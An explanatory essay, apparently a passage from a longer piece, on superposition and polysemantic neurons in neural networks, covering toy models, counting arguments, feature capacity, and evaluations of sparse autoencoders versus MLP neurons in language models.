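Suppose a neuron passes every check so far: it responds to lending and riversides with or without the word "bank", and removing it harms the model's predictions about both but about little else. Many researchers would then infer that the model stores these concepts in superposition because the layer has more features to represent than it has neurons. A feature is any property of the input that the model represents, usually as a direction in activation space. This explanation depends on how many features the whole layer represents, so evidence about one neuron can't establish it.

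### Three features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks trained on artificial data can represent more features than they have dimensions. A simple case has three features in two dimensions, with directions 120 degrees apart:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

The layer's activations, h, are the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. To read a feature back, the network takes the dot product of h with the feature's direction and applies ReLU. If every active feature has strength 1, the results are:

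| Active features | h | Dot products | After ReLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only feature 1 is active, the other two readings are −0.5 instead of zero. This is interference, and ReLU removes it. When two features are active, each reads at half its true strength. When all three are active, they cancel out, and h is the same as when none are active.

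The arrangement therefore works well only if the features are sparse, meaning that each is rarely active. Suppose each feature is active on 10% of inputs, independently of the others. The squared error, summed over the three features, then averages 0.0165. If the network instead represented features 1 and 2 in a dimension each and left out feature 3, the average error would be 0.1. But if each feature were active half the time, sharing would give an average error of 0.56, compared with 0.5 for leaving out feature 3.

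The networks that Elhage and colleagues trained followed this pattern. With five features in two dimensions, a network represented only the two most important when all five were active most of the time. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, the network represented four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, with directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

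Both dimensions in the three-feature case are polysemantic if we count negative activations as responses. The first takes the values 1, −0.5 and −0.5 for the three features, and the second responds to features 2 and 3 with opposite signs. GPT-2's neuron activations can barely go below zero, so its MLP layers would need a different arrangement.

How much the network can recover also depends on how it reads the features. In the second row of the table, subtracting the lowest dot product from the other two gives 1.5 and 1.5, and multiplying these by 2/3 gives the correct strengths, 1 and 1. The same rule works whenever one or two features are active, but no rule can recover the strengths when all three are. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore includes the method of reading in its definition, under which features are in superposition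 if their directions overlap and a single decoder of a stated kind recovers each one to within a stated error.

Real layers have many more dimensions than the toy model. Two random directions in 3,072 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in magnitude, compared with 0.5 in the toy case, and the number of possible nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. This makes superposition plausible in language models, but Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear which of their toy results generalize to real networks.

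### The counting argument

Another argument for superposition requires no experiment. A model stores more facts than it has neurons, so some neurons must help store several facts. If GPT-2 small stored 40,000 facts, for example, its 36,864 neurons would be too few for each fact to have its own.

A fact doesn't need its own neuron, because combinations of neurons can distinguish many facts. Ten neurons that are each on or off have 1,024 combinations, and one MLP layer of GPT-2 small contains about 4.7 million pairs of neurons.

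A model can use combinations of neurons without any neuron being polysemantic. For example, a model could have 200 neurons for countries and 50 for relations such as "capital of" and "currency of". The France neuron adds 1 to the scores of "Paris", "euro" and other answers about France, and the capital neuron adds 1 to the score of every capital. When both are active, "Paris" scores 2 and every other answer scores at most 1. These 250 neurons can recall 10,000 facts, although each represents only one country or relation. The model doesn't use superposition either, since it represents 250 features in 250 dimensions.

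Even if some facts must share a neuron, the count does not determine which ones. A model with 40,000 facts could save enough neurons by sharing them only between closely related facts, such as a country's capital and its largest city. Then no neuron would serve unrelated concepts, as premise 3 requires.

Superposition also depends on how many features the model represents, not on how many facts it knows, and nobody has counted those features. If a layer with 3,072 neurons represented more than 3,072 features as separate directions, some neurons would have to contribute to more than one feature. Neurons can also be shared without this kind of superposition, so finding shared neurons is not enough to establish it.

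### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

The simplest counterexample has two features and two neurons. The features have the directions (0.87, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0.87), which are the neurons' axes rotated by 30 degrees, so both neurons respond to both features. But two dimensions are enough to keep the two directions perpendicular, so the features don't interfere. The dot product of the activations with each direction recovers that feature exactly, even when both are active.

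The same is possible without negative activations. If the two neurons' activations are h₁ and h₂ and the feature directions are (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), the strength of the first feature is (h₁ − 0.5h₂)/0.75, and a similar formula gives the strength of the second. An MLP's nonlinearity does not rule this out. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) likewise treats superposition as a possible cause of only some polysemantic neurons.

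A computation may also require neurons that mix their inputs. For example, a network can multiply two numbers by using the identity

xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4.

One of its neurons might then respond to x + y. A researcher who varied x and y separately would find that the neuron responds to both, although the network represents only two quantities.

Training can also put two features on one neuron by accident. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues showed this in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (2024), using small networks with at least as many neurons as features. Each feature starts with small random weights on all the neurons. Training increases these weights in proportion to their size, while a penalty on activation shrinks them all by the same amount. The largest weight therefore outgrows the rest until a single neuron represents the feature.

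Two features sometimes start with their largest weights on the same neuron. If the weights have the same sign, the features interfere and the neuron stops representing one of them. If the signs are opposite, ReLU removes the interference at the output, and the neuron can continue to represent both features, one as positive activation and the other as negative.

With n features and m neurons, there are about n²/2 pairs of features. Each pair has a 1/m chance of starting on the same neuron and then a 1/2 chance of having opposite signs, so the expected number of polysemantic neurons is about n²/(4m). For 256 features, that is 64 polysemantic neurons in a layer of 256 and 4 in a layer of 4,096. Experiments across this range closely matched the formula, so some polysemantic neurons remained even with sixteen times as many neurons as features.

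In these experiments, however, each training input contained only one feature. If two features on the same neuron were active together, their contributions of 1 and −1 would cancel, so training would tend to separate them. Real text contains many features at once, so accidental sharing may be less common in language models. But unrelated features such as lending and riversides seldom occur together.

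This case also shows that definitions of superposition can conflict. The network does not meet the usual definition, because it has no more features than dimensions. But under a formal test from Elhage and colleagues, a network has superposition if the matrix of dot products between its feature directions has no inverse. This network meets that condition, despite having plenty of neurons, because two of its feature directions lie on the same line.

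### Which features share dimensions

When dimensions really are scarce, a network has to share some of them or ignore some features. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, worked out how it should divide them up. They define a feature's capacity as the fraction of a dimension it receives:

Cᵢ = (wᵢ · wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)².

In the three-feature case, each feature has a capacity of 1 / (1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3, and the three capacities sum to 2, the number of available dimensions. In the example rotated by 30 degrees, each feature has a capacity of 1, although both neurons are polysemantic. Capacity therefore measures interference between features, which is different from polysemanticity in neurons.

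Scherlis and colleagues analyzed a small network that has to compute the sum of its squared input features, each weighted by its importance. The network minimizes its error by giving each of the most important features its own dimension, ignoring the least important, and making the rest share dimensions.

For example, suppose each feature is active on one input in 11 and, when active, takes one of two opposite values. Let λ be the importance at which a feature gets a full dimension. This threshold depends on the number of dimensions. Features with an importance below λ/5 get no dimension, and one at 0.6λ gets half a dimension. If the features were active on at least a third of inputs, each would get either a full dimension or none, so no features would share a dimension.

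If language models behave similarly, the features that share dimensions should mostly be rare and only moderately important. But the inputs in this analysis are independent and have no meaning, so we can't use it to predict whether a lending feature will share dimensions with a riverside feature or a mortgage feature, and premise 3 still needs separate evidence.

### How sparse autoencoders separate features

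A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to recover separate features from shared neurons. It takes a layer's activations x and computes

f = ReLU(W(x − b) + c),

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ.

Here fᵢ is the activation of the SAE's unit i, and dᵢ is that unit's direction. Training adjusts W, b, c and the directions dᵢ to bring the reconstruction x̂ close to x while keeping most of the fᵢ at zero, often by penalizing their sum. An SAE usually has many more units than the layer has dimensions.

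In the three-feature case, feature 2 alone produces the activations (−0.5, 0.87), which involve both dimensions. An SAE with three units could learn the three feature directions and turn these activations into (0, 1, 0), where only the unit for feature 2 is active.

But an SAE with two units could also undo a simple rotation. Turning polysemantic neurons into interpretable units with an SAE therefore doesn't show whether superposition made the neurons polysemantic. The number of units doesn't show this either, because researchers choose it before training. Shi and colleagues also describe experiments in which SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored almost as well as fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

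Even the best possible SAE may have polysemantic units, according to Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026) in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*. Suppose a text involves Canada, hockey and winning, but the SAE can use only two units at a time. If each unit represents one concept, the SAE has to leave out one of the three. If a single unit represents Canada and hockey together, two units can cover all three. Training will favour the mixed unit if Canada and hockey occur together often enough.

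Mencattini and colleagues prove this for simplified data in which concepts have perpendicular directions, so the exact results may not hold for language models. Because this mechanism merges concepts that often occur together, it explains a unit that mixes Canada and hockey better than one that mixes lending and riversides.

### What evaluations of SAEs found

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* compares SAE units with the original coordinates of Gemma-2-2B. For each of four word classes, such as nouns and verbs, the researchers selected the 80 coordinates or SAE units with the highest average activation. All four classes shared about 38% of the selected coordinates, but only about 18% of the selected units in an SAE with 16,000 units and a still lower percentage in one with 65,000.

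The researchers also measured how well activations separate concepts, on a scale from 0 to 1, and how selectively they could suppress one concept. Selectivity is the loss of accuracy on the target concept minus the average loss on the others:

| Measure | Original coordinates | SAE with 16,000 units | SAE with 65,000 units |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separation, word classes | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
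| Separation, encyclopedia categories | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Selectivity, word classes | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| Selectivity, encyclopedia categories | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.40 |

Some of the improvement in separation may come from how the score is calculated. A unit gets a perfect score if all its activations fall on one concept, even if it fires only once in the dataset. SAE units fire rarely by design, so more of them will get perfect scores this way.

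The selectivity results don't have this problem, but they depend on how the researchers suppress a concept. The table uses a method that reduces an activation more when it is more likely to have come from the target concept. With this method, SAEs did better than the original coordinates in 38 of 40 comparisons. When the researchers set the relevant units to zero instead, SAEs did better in only 19 of 40. This suggests many SAE units still respond to several concepts, though often at different strengths.

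The original coordinates in this study belong to the model's hidden state, so the study does not show that SAE units are better than MLP neurons.

SAE units also vary in quality. Zhang and Wang found that an LLM's descriptions predicted activations slightly less well for the quarter of units that contribute most to total activation. The gap was statistically significant for five of the seven SAE types they tested. One of the other two was JumpReLU, the type used in the Gemma comparison, but they suspect that their settings for those two types left too many units active.

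They found a similar gap in 210 SAEs trained on artificial data, where they knew the true concepts and did not need an LLM judge. Poor descriptions are therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap.

The most heavily used units were also more redundant. Zhang and Wang counted two units as near-duplicates if the cosine between their directions was above 0.7. In the median SAE, units in the top quarter had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates as the average active unit.

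SAE units that are near-duplicates can fire on different text. In an SAE trained on the small language model Pythia-160M, one unit fires on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". In Zhang and Wang's sample, the first fired 316 times and the second 57 times, but they fired together only 7 times. Their directions have a cosine similarity of 0.74, and adding either direction to the model's activations raised the score of the same test token by similar amounts (0.56 and 0.61). The SAE seems to have split one effect between two units, so a researcher who removed only one could easily miss half of it.

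### Using MLP neurons directly

These flaws raise the question of whether SAEs are needed. Arora and colleagues ran their verb-form test in Llama 3.1 8B on both SAE units and MLP neurons.

With integrated gradients, they needed somewhat more neurons than SAE units. The gap closed when they switched to RelP, an attribution method that replaces the model's nonlinear steps with linear approximations for each input. They counted a neuron separately at each token position, so the roughly 200 neurons they needed may include repeats.

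Using neurons also avoids reconstruction error. An SAE only approximates the model's activations, so an explanation in terms of its units leaves out part of what the model computes. In their SAE experiments, Arora and colleagues had to count this error as an extra unit.

They also traced how the model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For this question, they found 257 neurons with high attribution scores. They picked out 23 with particularly clear descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including one for Texas and one for naming a capital. For five of the six groups, changing the group's activations changed the model's top answer. When they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capitals of other states.

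Arora and colleagues could make the model name the state instead of its capital in most of their 50 questions by changing the activation of just one neuron from the group for saying a capital.

This is good evidence that individual neurons can be useful units of explanation, but it does not show that they are monosemantic. One neuron in the group for saying "Austin" has the description "words ending in 'un'", and one in the Dallas group responds mainly to Houston. A neuron could also be essential for naming capitals but do something unrelated in other text, and an experiment on capitals would not reveal this.

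Choosing between "is" and "are" may also be unusually easy to explain with neurons. Grammatical number matters in a large share of English sentences, and Scherlis and colleagues' analysis suggests that a network would give such an important feature its own dimensions. Rare facts would be a harder test, because the features behind them are more likely to share dimensions. If explaining how a model handles rare facts took far more neurons than SAE units, that would be a reason to keep using SAEs, although features that are simply rotated relative to the neurons could produce the same result without superposition.
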